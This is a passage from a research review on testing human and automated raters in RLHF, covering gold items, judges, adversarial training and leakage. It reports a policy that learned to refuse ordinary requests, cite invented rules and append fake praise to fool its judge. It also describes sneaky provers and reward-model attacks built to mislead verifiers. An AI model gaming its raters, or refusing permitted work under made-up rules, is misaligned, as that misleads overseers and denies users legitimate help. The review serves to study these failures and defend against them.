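*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models match individual users' preferences, reports lower rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Two rival benchmarks did worse. However, these correlations are weak evidence. They are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the ranking contained only six reward models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

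### Accurate raters that teach slowly

Accuracy can also fail to predict a policy's quality for a reason that has nothing to do with fooling the rater. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks outputs, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

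(variance of the reward)^(−1/3),

where the variance is taken over the outputs the policy is likely to produce. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound on the time is ten times larger. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach more slowly than a very inaccurate one. And since the variance depends on the policy's own outputs, a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another.

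Razin and colleagues support this with experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases a policy improved more when they trained it on a proxy than on the true reward, because the proxy's scores were more spread out.

A policy learns slowly from a rater that gives all the likely outputs similar scores, but it also has little to exploit, as with rater B in the earlier example. So a weak correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality doesn't prove that accurate raters are easy to fool. To show that, the studies would need to report how often each reward model preferred a worse output after optimization, and most report only how good the final policy was.

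### Judges validated on one kind of output and used on another

*A Coin Flip for Safety* directly examines the mistakes of AI judges that decide whether a model's answer to a dangerous request is harmful. Researchers use these judges to count how often attacks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) succeed. They usually validate a judge by comparing its decisions with human labels on a fixed set of answers, where agreement tends to be very high.

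*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that the outputs in real safety tests differ from the sets used to validate judges in three ways. Attacks distort the answers they produce (attack shift). A judge validated on one model's answers has to assess answers from other models, which write differently (model shift). Some types of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognize than explicit violence (data shift). The researchers tested four judges against more than 6,000 human labels. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance on average.

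Some attacks effectively optimize against the judge. One method generates up to 10,000 answers to a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them as harmful. With that many attempts, the judge is likely to flag at least one by mistake. In one comparison, this attack looked the most successful until the researchers corrected for such mistakes, and then it was the least successful. As several of the attacks progressed, people didn't rate the outputs as any more harmful.

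The near-chance result covers only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, because the researchers limited human labeling to those answers to save effort. This left out most of the plain refusals, which the four judges would probably have classified correctly, so the result doesn't describe their accuracy on everything that attacks produce. It is a better guide to their accuracy on hard cases, which are the ones that optimization against a judge tends to leave.

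Paid labelers supplied about two thirds of the human labels, after passing a quiz on a small gold set of ten pre-labeled examples. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful. Nobody had optimized the answers to fool these labelers in particular, so the quiz may well have been enough.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem. On some types of request the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, and when all the others misjudged an answer, the remaining judge usually did too. A developer who took the judges' agreement as evidence of correctness would have missed the mistakes they shared. A gold set has the same weakness when its correct answers are decided by consensus.

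### Policies that learned to fool the reference judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, come closest to scoring raters on a fixed set and then measuring their resistance. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some that gave a score immediately and others that reasoned in writing first. They measured each smaller judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 fixed examples, then used that judge to train policies for up to 1,200 steps.

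Almost every policy eventually received close to the top score from the judge used to train it. The reference judge's scores for the same policies varied much more.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge on fixed set (100 = perfect) | Reference judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given scoring guidelines | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning copied from reference judge | 89.3 | High |
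| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Low |

(14B means 14 billion parameters.)

A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement on the 738 fixed-set examples would have picked one that led to policies the reference judge rated poorly. A judge that scored nearly four points lower led to policies the reference judge rated highly. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point on the fixed set, but one led to highly rated policies and the other to poorly rated ones. Among these judges, the outcome depended on whether a judge had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

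Liu, Yu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from the most successful policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and consistently found the same strategy. The model refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against each one, and added text that was made to look like a separate assessment and praised the refusal. The reference judge accepted this strategy even though its instructions already warned against such tricks and the researchers added further warnings.

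The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers from different models, this policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. The policies trained from two other base models did less well.

This changes what the last column of the table means. The high scores came at least partly from a failure of the reference judge, and the 4B judge had presumably copied its weaknesses along with its reasoning. Agreement with a reference judge can't expose a mistake that both judges make. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same problem with people, where failures in training and evaluation will be correlated if developers use human approval for both.

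The policies' scores from the reference judge rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly, so a developer who sampled the outputs early might have seen nothing unusual. Most of the rise in false approvals also came late in the earlier worked example.

### How far people resemble automated raters

A person who asked for an essay and got a refusal would not approve it, whatever the text after the refusal claimed. So the particular weaknesses in these studies often won't carry over to people. But people might still show the same pattern of scoring well on a fixed set while resisting optimized persuasion poorly.

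The studies differ in what stands in for the human rater. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, it is the reference judge, which is right by definition. The rise and fall in its scores therefore shows a policy exploiting an imitation of the raters, not fooling the raters themselves. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since real labelers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. If policies exploited only the imitation, a developer could catch the problem by sending the policy's new outputs back to the raters.

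The study by Liu, Yu and colleagues is a better model of human raters because its reference judge was fallible. The policy never trained on that judge's own scores, but it learned to fool the judge by training against a smaller judge that imitated it. This happened only when the smaller judge had access to the reference judge's reasoning. When smaller judges learned from scores alone, the reference judge rejected the resulting policies. People's ratings also reach a policy indirectly, through a reward model, which usually learns only from their choices. The result is therefore mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a policy will often find mistakes in the reward model that people don't share. That isn't guaranteed, because human raters in the disputed RLHF experiment did approve more wrong answers after the policy was trained.

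People can also change as they work. They can look up a claim, notice that the same odd phrase keeps appearing, or act on a warning. In the quiz experiment with Claude, people became harder to mislead as they went on, whereas a frozen reward model stays vulnerable to the same trick. But people may not check a claim even when they can. The raters who saw assertive answers had search engines available and still missed most of the errors.

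Other differences favor the automated rater. People get tired, so a gold score measured in the morning may overstate a rater's accuracy that evening. A developer can use adversarial training to retrain a reward model overnight on the outputs that fooled it. Warning a hundred people about one known trick is just as quick, but teaching them to look for evidence against an answer that seems well supported takes much longer.

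Perhaps the most important difference is that a policy rarely trains on one person's approval. A reward model usually pools ratings from many people, so a weakness most of them share, such as trust in a confident tone, affects the model far more than a weakness only one rater has. Keeping only the raters with the best gold scores may not remove a shared weakness.

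## Gold items written or generated to fool raters

A developer who suspects that raters share a weakness can test for it directly, by adding gold items with deliberately convincing wrong answers. Making and using these adversarial gold items takes six steps:

1. Choose a question whose correct answer somebody has verified.
2. Produce a wrong answer to it.
3. Make the wrong answer convincing, for example by adding supporting details or removing the slips that raters look for first.
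4. Have an expert confirm, without a rater's time limit, that the answer really is wrong.
5. Mix it unmarked into the raters' ordinary work, along with correct answers in the same style.
6. Count how often raters approve the wrong answers, and report this rate separately from ordinary gold-set accuracy.

Raters A and B from the earlier example show why the separate score in step 6 matters. A catches more ordinary mistakes than B but approves 90% of tailored errors, while B approves only 30%. Suppose the gold set has 100 wrong answers, including 95 that follow the starting model's mix and five tailored errors that the developer added.

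| Expected false approvals | 95 from the starting mix | 5 added tailored errors | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Rater B | 10.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

A still looks like the better rater on the combined score, but scoring the five tailored errors separately would put B ahead about 97% of the time. Tailoring errors requires finding the weakness first, and methods for making adversarial items differ mainly in how they find it.

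### Altering correct answers

The easiest way to make such items is to damage correct answers automatically. Oleson and colleagues proposed this method in 2011 and called it "programmatic gold." A developer starts with items whose answers are known to be correct and writes programs that introduce mistakes workers tend to overlook. If workers check business listings, for example, a program might replace the phone number with another company's. The altered items need no hand labeling, because the program made the error. Oleson and colleagues expanded 10 gold items into 22,000 this way, far too many for workers to memorize.

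The method assumes that workers' errors fall into discrete, known sets, so that the developer can write an alteration for each. This is reasonable for material that doesn't change in response to workers' mistakes, such as business listings. But a policy in training produces more of whatever errors its raters approve, including kinds that nobody has listed. A gold set built from six alterations covers six kinds of error, whether it contains 60 items or 22,000.

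A simple alteration also makes an answer wrong without making it convincing. If a program changes one figure in a sound argument, the rest of the argument still supports the original figure, and a careful rater may notice the mismatch. The fabricated answer about open-access journals had no such mismatch, because every invented statistic supported the wrong option.

### Answers that people write to mislead

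Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labelers to write two summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One summary was honest, and the other was misleading, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. The labelers also recorded what the flaw was. Other labelers then looked for flaws, with access to the passage and no time limit. They found the intended flaw only 27% of the time, and 45% of the time when they could also see eight critiques from a language model. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

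These labelers knew their job was to find flaws, so raters asked only for a score might notice even fewer. But a labeler who missed the intended flaw might still have marked the summary down for another reason, so 73% isn't a false-approval rate.

Recording the exact flaw in a wrong answer also lets the developer check whether a rater found it, by asking her to explain her decision. Under ordinary gold scoring, a rater gets credit for rejecting a wrong answer even if she did so for a bad reason, such as disliking its tone.

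*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used programs with planted bugs to train a critic, a language model that points out problems in code. Contractors took ChatGPT's answers to real requests, edited subtle bugs into them and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing AI critic on the edited code and were told to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both AI critics and the research team to find. So a developer may be able to use an AI checker to make gold items harder for people too.

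McAleese and colleagues compared the planted bugs with natural ones, which ChatGPT had produced by itself and a rater had already caught. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. But this comparison leaves out the natural bugs that raters missed, which are the ones an adversarial gold set should imitate. Planted bugs could be harder to find than the caught bugs and still easier to find than the missed ones.

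The planted bugs were also of different kinds. The critic was trained mostly on planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it stopped reporting many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A rater who gets feedback on planted errors might narrow her search in the same way. The software probe is a more extreme case, since it detected planted deception but almost none of the errors from RLHF.

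Even so, training critics on planted bugs helped with natural ones. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both kinds in automated evaluations. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because contractors agree more about which critique is better when they know where a bug is.

Gold items can also come from natural errors that have already fooled a rater. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless." When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers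 that the critic had flagged, and some critiques may have misled the contractor. But the answers that a slow check confirms are wrong would make good adversarial gold items, because they come from the policy itself and a rater has already approved them.

A developer can find hard items by sampling if a program can check the answers. In a further experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to programming-contest problems and used test suites to separate those that passed from those that failed. They showed contractors one of each and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, even though nobody had tried to make the failing programs persuasive.

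### Answers that a model learns to write

Writing misleading answers by hand is slow, and people may not think of the errors that a policy would find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write such answers. Their method is a game between two language models on grade-school math problems. The prover writes a solution, and a smaller verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. The prover's prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

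In the simplest version, the reward for solution z to problem x is

R = V(x, z) if the solution suits the role, and −2 otherwise,

where V is the verifier's score and −2 is lower than practically any score it gives. Kirchner and colleagues got better results from a variant that puts more weight on convincing the verifier. In that variant, any solution with a below-average score earns −1, whether or not it suits the role.

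In each training round, the researchers train a verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, and then train a prover against it. Both models start each round from their original versions, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

The game's two goals are completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same type. This is an extreme form of resistance, because it requires a false-approval rate of zero on any mix of errors a prover might choose. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover gives its best response. The proof assumes the prover can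 be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, which real models only approximate.

In early rounds, sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were more subtle. In one problem, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. They need three gallons, so each should pay $75. The sneaky solution adds up the areas correctly but then divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. It correctly rounds this up to four gallons and concludes that each person pays $100.

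It is less certain that these solutions fool people. Kirchner and colleagues report that people judged a fairly high share of sneaky solutions correctly, but that the share fell from round to round. This comes from a pilot study with 10 people, who had one minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain some of the fall, and practice could have hidden some of it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Their main study, with 75 people and almost 16,000 judgments, left out the sneaky solutions. In it, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

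The prover-verifier training also had a problem that could affect any adversarial gold set. In the first round, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that a very small classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. A verifier trained on such solutions can learn to recognize the sneaky style without finding any mistakes. By the last round, the classifier did little better than chance. With the simpler reward, the two styles stayed distinct, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

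Human raters could use the same shortcut. If every answer with a named expert and a precise statistic is a trap, raters will soon reject such answers without checking them, and their scores will improve for the wrong reason. The correct answers in step 5 are meant to prevent this. Before using a set, a developer can also train a small classifier to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and revise the set if the classifier succeeds too easily. McAleese and colleagues ran a similar check on their planted bugs and found that small models struggled to tell edited code from unedited code.

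### Whether resistance carries over to new attacks

A rater who does well on one kind of adversarial item may not resist other kinds. The available evidence is indirect, because it comes from automated raters trained on adversarial examples. But if training against one attack gives no protection against others, a good score on one kind of item probably doesn't predict much about the rest. Few researchers have tested whether protection carries over. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) points out that evaluations of adversarial training rarely cover other attacks, model families or tasks.

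Kirchner and colleagues attacked verifiers from successive rounds with three newly trained provers, each using a different reward. One prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, regardless of whether its solutions were correct, which is close to ordinary RLHF. The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all three attacks for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round.

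Transfer was weaker in the other direction. When verifiers learned from a prover rewarded only for the scores they gave it, they generally resisted that attack for longer but only sometimes became more robust to the other attacks. All of these attacks used reinforcement learning on the same kind of math problem, and Kirchner and colleagues say their tests are far from complete.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed a method called Adv-RM for tasks without a verified answer. It uses a second reward model in place of an answer key. Where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is the second one, they train a policy to maximize

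R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

as long as R₁ gives response y a higher score than the starting model's average for prompt x. They set λ between 8 and 12, which strongly favors responses that the second model considers terrible. They then add about 1,000 successful responses to R₁'s training data, each as the losing side of a comparison, and retrain it from scratch.

Human judges confirmed that 79–100% of the sampled attacks on three leading reward models worked. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

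After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. The retrained model also held up better in ordinary RLHF, where policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. This transfer from a deliberate attack to ordinary optimization is the kind a developer most needs. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* notes that Bukharin and colleagues didn't try the standard attacks on their retrained models, so it is unknown whether the benefit extends to other deliberate attacks.

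The retrained reward model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.3% for the conventional model. A developer who saw only these scores would have had little reason to expect one model to withstand so much more optimization than the other. This is only one pair of models, but it clearly shows that resistance can change while accuracy on a fixed set stays almost the same.

The policies got worse when Bukharin and colleagues added more than about 1,000 adversarial examples, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

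*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a different drawback of training on adversarial data. The experiment randomly assigned workers to write questions either in the usual way or while trying to make a model answer wrongly. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of tests from other domains. Raters trained on adversarial items might likewise get worse at ordinary work, so a developer who trains them this way should keep the ordinary gold set to check for this.

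Resistance partly generalized in these experiments, but people may differ from models. A person who learns to distrust one invented quotation might become suspicious of all quotations, or only of those attributed to the same expert.

### What the scores leave out

A rater's false-approval rate on adversarial items doesn't estimate how often she approves the policy's wrong answers, since the developer chose the items for being convincing. The selection method can also make the items look more convincing than they are. Suppose every wrong answer in a pool has a 20% chance of fooling any given rater, and the developer keeps those that fool at least two of three pilot raters. About 10% of the pool will pass by luck. The pilot raters will have approved these answers 69% of the time on average, but new raters will approve them only 20% of the time. So the developer has to measure the items' difficulty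 with raters who didn't help choose them.

Good items take time to make, so each rater will see only a few. If a rater's true false-approval rate is 30%, an estimate from 20 items has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a rater with a severe weakness but not to rank fairly similar raters. A group's average can be much more precise if the group sees enough different items. It may also be more useful, because a reward model usually learns from many raters.

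Gold items can cover only the weaknesses that their makers find. Adv-RM uses the second reward model to identify bad responses. If both models score a bad response highly, the attacking policy gets little reward for producing it, and the weakness that the models share stays hidden. A generator optimized against an automated rater may also find weaknesses that differ from those of human raters, who would immediately notice gibberish in the middle of an answer but might trust a false quotation.

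The need for a verified answer also limits the choice of task. Kirchner and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which they tested only on grade-school math, where a rater can redo the calculation. A rater judging medical advice or a policy argument may have to rely more on whether the answer seems well informed. She could be easier to persuade there than her score on checkable tasks suggests.

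Planting flaws gets around part of this problem. A person who adds a false claim to an essay knows it is there, even if nobody could write a complete answer key for the essay. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly to get a method for open-ended tasks. But planting works best for flaws in one identifiable place, and McAleese and colleagues point out that a real bug can be spread over many lines of a program. An argument can likewise mislead through emphasis without containing a false statement.

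Raters can also do well on adversarial items by rejecting too many outputs. Suppose 80 of every 100 outputs are correct. A rater approves 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones, so she makes 8 + 4 = 12 mistakes. After months of adversarial items, she approves only 20% of the wrong ones but rejects 20% of the correct ones. Her false-approval rate has halved, but she now makes 4 + 16 = 20 mistakes.

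There seems to be no published study of whether frequent traps have this effect on raters, but automated checkers show a similar trade-off. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), the AI safety organization Redwood Research trained classifiers to reject story continuations in which somebody gets injured. Four classifiers all wrongly rejected some harmless continuations, including a sentence about a cracked mirror that followed a description of a cut face. These examples show how a checker can react to a suspicious context when nothing is wrong, though they alone don't show that adversarial training caused the mistakes.

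General suspicion may not improve the policy. In the formula for the trained policy, only differences in approval matter, so lowering every approval probability by the same amount doesn't change the policy. The rater in the first worked example approved 90% of correct answers and 80% of tailored errors. If traps make her more suspicious and these rates fall to 60% and 50%, her score on tailored gold items improves by 30 points. But correct answers still have a 10-point lead, so at any β, training produces the same ratio of tailored errors to correct answers. If her approval of correct answers fell further, to 45%, she would approve tailored errors more often, and more training would favor them despite her better score. A developer therefore needs to know how often raters reject correct answers that are as polished as the traps.

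## Replacing gold items as the model changes

Even a well-made gold set becomes less useful over time. Raters may learn to recognize its items, which is called leakage, and the policy may drift toward answers unlike those in the set. Replacing old items with new ones can address both problems, but only if the new items come from the right source.

### Raters who recognize the items

CrowdFlower saw overall accuracy fall from 97% to 85% by the fourth job in a series, as one group of workers learned the gold items. Workers who recognize the gold items can answer those correctly and do the rest carelessly, so their gold scores would have shown little of the decline.

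Workers don't need good memories to identify gold items. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed that workers who pool what they have seen can identify gold items by how often they appear. Its example is a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold items under CrowdFlower's default settings. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten gold items, then sees one more on each page of ten items. Three workers judge each ordinary item, but each gold item would appear about 14 times even if every worker completed nine pages.

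*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), by the same team, tested the idea on records of real jobs. In one job, 230 people had labeled political texts, and 4.3% of the items were gold. The researchers simulated all the workers sharing information and answering only the suspected gold items. The workers would have saved about half their time, and their measured accuracy would have fallen by 4%, staying above the 70% needed to keep working. If only a tenth of the workers had taken part, they would have saved very little time.

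People may not behave this cynically. Checco and colleagues also ran an experiment with 244 workers, some of whom could see which items were gold. These workers spent longer on the gold items, but their accuracy on the others didn't fall. They knew the researchers had supplied this information, which may have made them more careful.

Leakage can also mislead a developer whose raters are honest. Suppose a rater is 85% accurate on items she hasn't seen before but remembers the answers to 40% of the gold set. Her gold score will be 91%, even though her other ratings are no better than before.

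A larger gold set makes gold items harder to recognize, but Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the gold share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job. Choosing the least-used gold item each time made almost no difference in their simulation. They say the ideal would be a constant supply of new, program-generated items that don't resemble each other too closely, but that this would be costly to set up. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) also proposes generating gold items automatically, but tests its approach only in a simplified model.

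### Why new items of the old kind aren't enough

In the style model, leakage inflates a rater's score on the gold mix g, and fresh items drawn from g correct this. Drift is a change in the policy's mix p, which fresh items from g don't reflect. A developer could therefore replace every gold item each week and still learn nothing about the policy's new mistakes.

Developers already deal with drift when they train reward models. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) notes that a reward model gets much worse at telling good responses from bad ones when the policy's responses change, and that several teams therefore keep updating their preference data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reports reward model accuracy over repeated rounds of data collection. On later batches, the reward models were about 55–60% accurate for one kind of chat data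 and 50–55% for another, where guessing between two responses would score 50%. Accuracy on a batch improved once the reward model had trained on it, but even the final versions scored only 75% and 65% on all the data combined, so drift was not the only difficulty.

Human raters may cope better with unfamiliar answers than a reward model does, and drift probably matters more for some tasks than others. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early system that collected ratings of the policy's latest outputs throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. These updates were important for summarization but not for simpler tasks in which the model continued a text in a particular style.

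New ratings give the reward model data on what raters think of the policy's latest outputs, but they don't show whether the raters are right. If a developer refreshes the ratings but not the gold set, raters judge new kinds of answers while the developer still checks their accuracy on old ones.

### Drawing items from the current policy

To keep up with drift, a developer has to build gold items from what the policy produces now:

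1. Save a copy of the current policy and draw a random sample of its outputs, using the same prompts that raters see.
2. Give the sample to experts who have more time than the raters and better tools, such as the full source text or the ability to run a program on many tests.
3. Mix the items that the experts have settled into the raters' work before the next round of training begins.
4. Report the false-approval rate on these items separately, and use it to decide whether the new ratings are good enough to train on.

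The timing in step 3 matters because the policy keeps changing while the experts work. Suppose the policy in the worked example has reached β = 10, so raters approve 71% of its wrong answers. The gold set's estimate depends on which version of the policy wrote the wrong answers in the set.

| Version that supplied the gold set | False-approval rate on the gold set | Shortfall from 71% |
|---|---|---|
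| β = 0 | 6.8% | 64 points |
| β = 5 | 19% | 52 points |
| β = 8 | 53% | 18 points |
| β = 9 | 64% | 7 points |

A gold set drawn from a trained policy at β = 5 includes many tailored errors but still misses most of the problem.

### How often to refresh, and what it costs

A fixed replacement schedule fits this pattern badly. The false-approval rate rises by less than two points between β = 0 and β = 2, so replacing the set there would be mostly wasted effort, but it rises by 21 points between β = 5 and β = 7. A developer could instead replace the set whenever the policy has moved a certain distance from the version that supplied its items.

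In principle, Pinsker's inequality can limit how far the policy may change before the gold items need replacing. When every answer is wrong, as in the worked example, a divergence of at most 0.02 nats between the two versions means the false-approval rate has changed by at most 10 percentage points. But this limit is far too strict to be practical, because drawing two responses and keeping the better one already produces a divergence of about 0.19 nats. A more realistic approach is to have experts check a small sample from every saved version of the policy, and build a full set when raters start approving more of the errors in these samples. Leakage needs a separate rule, based on how many times raters have seen an item.

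Replacing gold items mainly takes expert time. If 20% of the policy's outputs are wrong, experts have to judge about 500 outputs to find 100 wrong ones. At 15 minutes each, roughly the time it takes to read one of the long passages in Wen and colleagues' study, this takes 125 hours. With one rater judging each wrong answer, the estimated false-approval rate would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. If training has reduced wrong answers to 0.2% of outputs, as in the more favorable version of the worked example, finding 100 of them takes 50,000 judgments and 12,500 hours.

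Developers could save time by sending experts the outputs most likely to be informative. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a similar approach called active reward modeling, which selects the comparisons that would teach a reward model the most. But a set chosen this way isn't a fair sample of the policy's errors, so the developer would still need some randomly chosen items to estimate the policy's overall false-approval rate.

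*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes repeated rounds of rating and retraining as effective but expensive and time-consuming. Expert labels cost more per item than ordinary ratings, but a developer can reuse each one to check many raters until it leaks.

### Comparing scores from different sets

Replacing gold items makes raters' scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a group of raters averages 94% on one gold set and 86% on its replacement. The raters may have become careless, or the new items may be harder.

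The usual solution is to keep some items in both sets. If the group scores 94% on the shared items both times, the new items are probably harder. If its score on the shared items also falls to 86%, the raters have probably become less accurate. *CharacterFlywheel* makes a similar comparison for reward models by testing every version on the same combined data, so changes in the test can't explain the improvement between versions.

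The shared items have to last longer than the rest, so they are the most likely to leak. If raters have memorized them, their scores on these items will stay high, and the developer may conclude that the new items are harder when the raters' work has actually declined. Showing the shared items less often reduces this risk. A developer who only wants to compare raters with each other doesn't need shared items, because everyone can take the new set at the same time.

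Another reason to keep some old items is that a policy might return to an old kind of error if raters stop watching for it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that, in simulations of repeated RLHF, reward models worked much better when they trained on preference data from every round instead of just the latest one, though checking raters is a different task.

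### Experts who can't tell either

The main objection to drawing gold items from the current policy is that its answers may persuade the experts too. Experts can check a false claim about a specialized subject for an hour and still miss the error, especially if the answer quotes real sources selectively. The gold set then includes a wrong answer labeled as correct.

Experts will also leave some answers unsettled. If the developer drops these, the most convincing errors become rarer in the gold set, much as they do when a developer keeps only the items on which raters agree. Suppose experts recognize every plain and assertive error from the policy at β = 10 but only 40% of the tailored ones. The errors they recognize would give a false-approval rate of 61% instead of 71%. If they recognize only 10% of the tailored errors, the rate falls to 38%. Both calculations assume that the tailored errors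 experts recognize fool raters as often as the ones experts miss. The recognized ones probably fool raters less often, so the reported rates would be even lower.

The new items are still useful despite this serious problem. The developer would get a much clearer warning even from a figure of 38% than from the original set's 6.8%. Because the policy trains on raters' approval and not on the experts' verdicts, the experts should resist it better wherever their weaknesses differ from the raters'.

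A developer can also report unsettled answers instead of dropping them. Suppose experts review 100 answers that raters approved and find 60 right, 15 wrong and 25 impossible to settle. If the settled verdicts are correct, between 15% and 40% of the approvals were mistaken. If the unsettled share grows from one round to the next, the policy may be shifting toward answers the experts can't check.

### Whether enough fresh labels solve the problem

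*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that all current machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack and that this vulnerability causes serious problems for existing alignment proposals. In RLHF, the policy can exploit a weakness in the reward model.

A critic of the post replied that poor robustness mostly makes RLHF less sample-efficient, so it needs more human labels to reach the same result. Some of the outputs that exploit a weakness go to human raters, who mark them down, and the reward model learns from the correction. It may still have other weaknesses, but it only has to be accurate about the outputs that the current policy is likely to give. On this view, developers need to collect labels often enough, not build a reward model that can withstand every attack. The critic expects larger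 models to need fewer labels.

In reply, the post's side accepts much of this for ordinary RLHF but disputes how many labels it would take. If the reward model learns a general lesson from each correction, the number of labels may be manageable. If people have to correct almost every exploit separately, the number could grow exponentially, and the policy might find new exploits faster than people can label them.

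The simulations by Wolf and colleagues partly support the critic. In each of four rounds, they collected new labels on the latest policy's outputs, then retrained the reward model and the policy. Exploitation of the reward model generally decreased with each round. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth under every method. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the results are little evidence of how many labels a leading system would need.

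All the labels in these simulations came from a fixed reference judge, whose verdicts were correct by definition. The critic's argument depends on similarly reliable human raters, and the critic states that they must be adversarially robust to the AI. This is a demanding condition because it assumes that raters resist optimized persuasion.

Without that condition, more labels don't help. In the worked example, the reward already matches the rater's approval exactly, as if the developer had unlimited labels, and the policy still moves toward tailored errors. New ratings from the same rater would confirm that she likes these answers, so they wouldn't change the reward model. Expert-labeled items from the current policy can reveal the problem, as long as the experts can recognize the errors.

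## Red-team tests of the raters themselves

Gold items drawn from the current policy cover the errors it makes now. With more training, the policy may produce wrong answers that raters accept more readily, and a developer would like to find those first. In a red-team probe, a person or model searches for wrong outputs that a given group of raters will approve.

A gold set is a fixed list, but in a probe the tester sees which outputs the raters approved and uses this to choose the next one. The result is a false-approval rate at a stated search effort, such as 30% after 100 attempts. The rate is hard to interpret without the effort, because most raters will approve some wrong answer if the tester keeps trying.

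*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) offers a reason to test reviewers this way. It argues that when AI agents do safety research for people to check, optimization pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that agents will make errors that don't resemble human ones. If so, people who write gold items from their own experience of mistakes will leave many of these errors out.

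### How search effort changes the result

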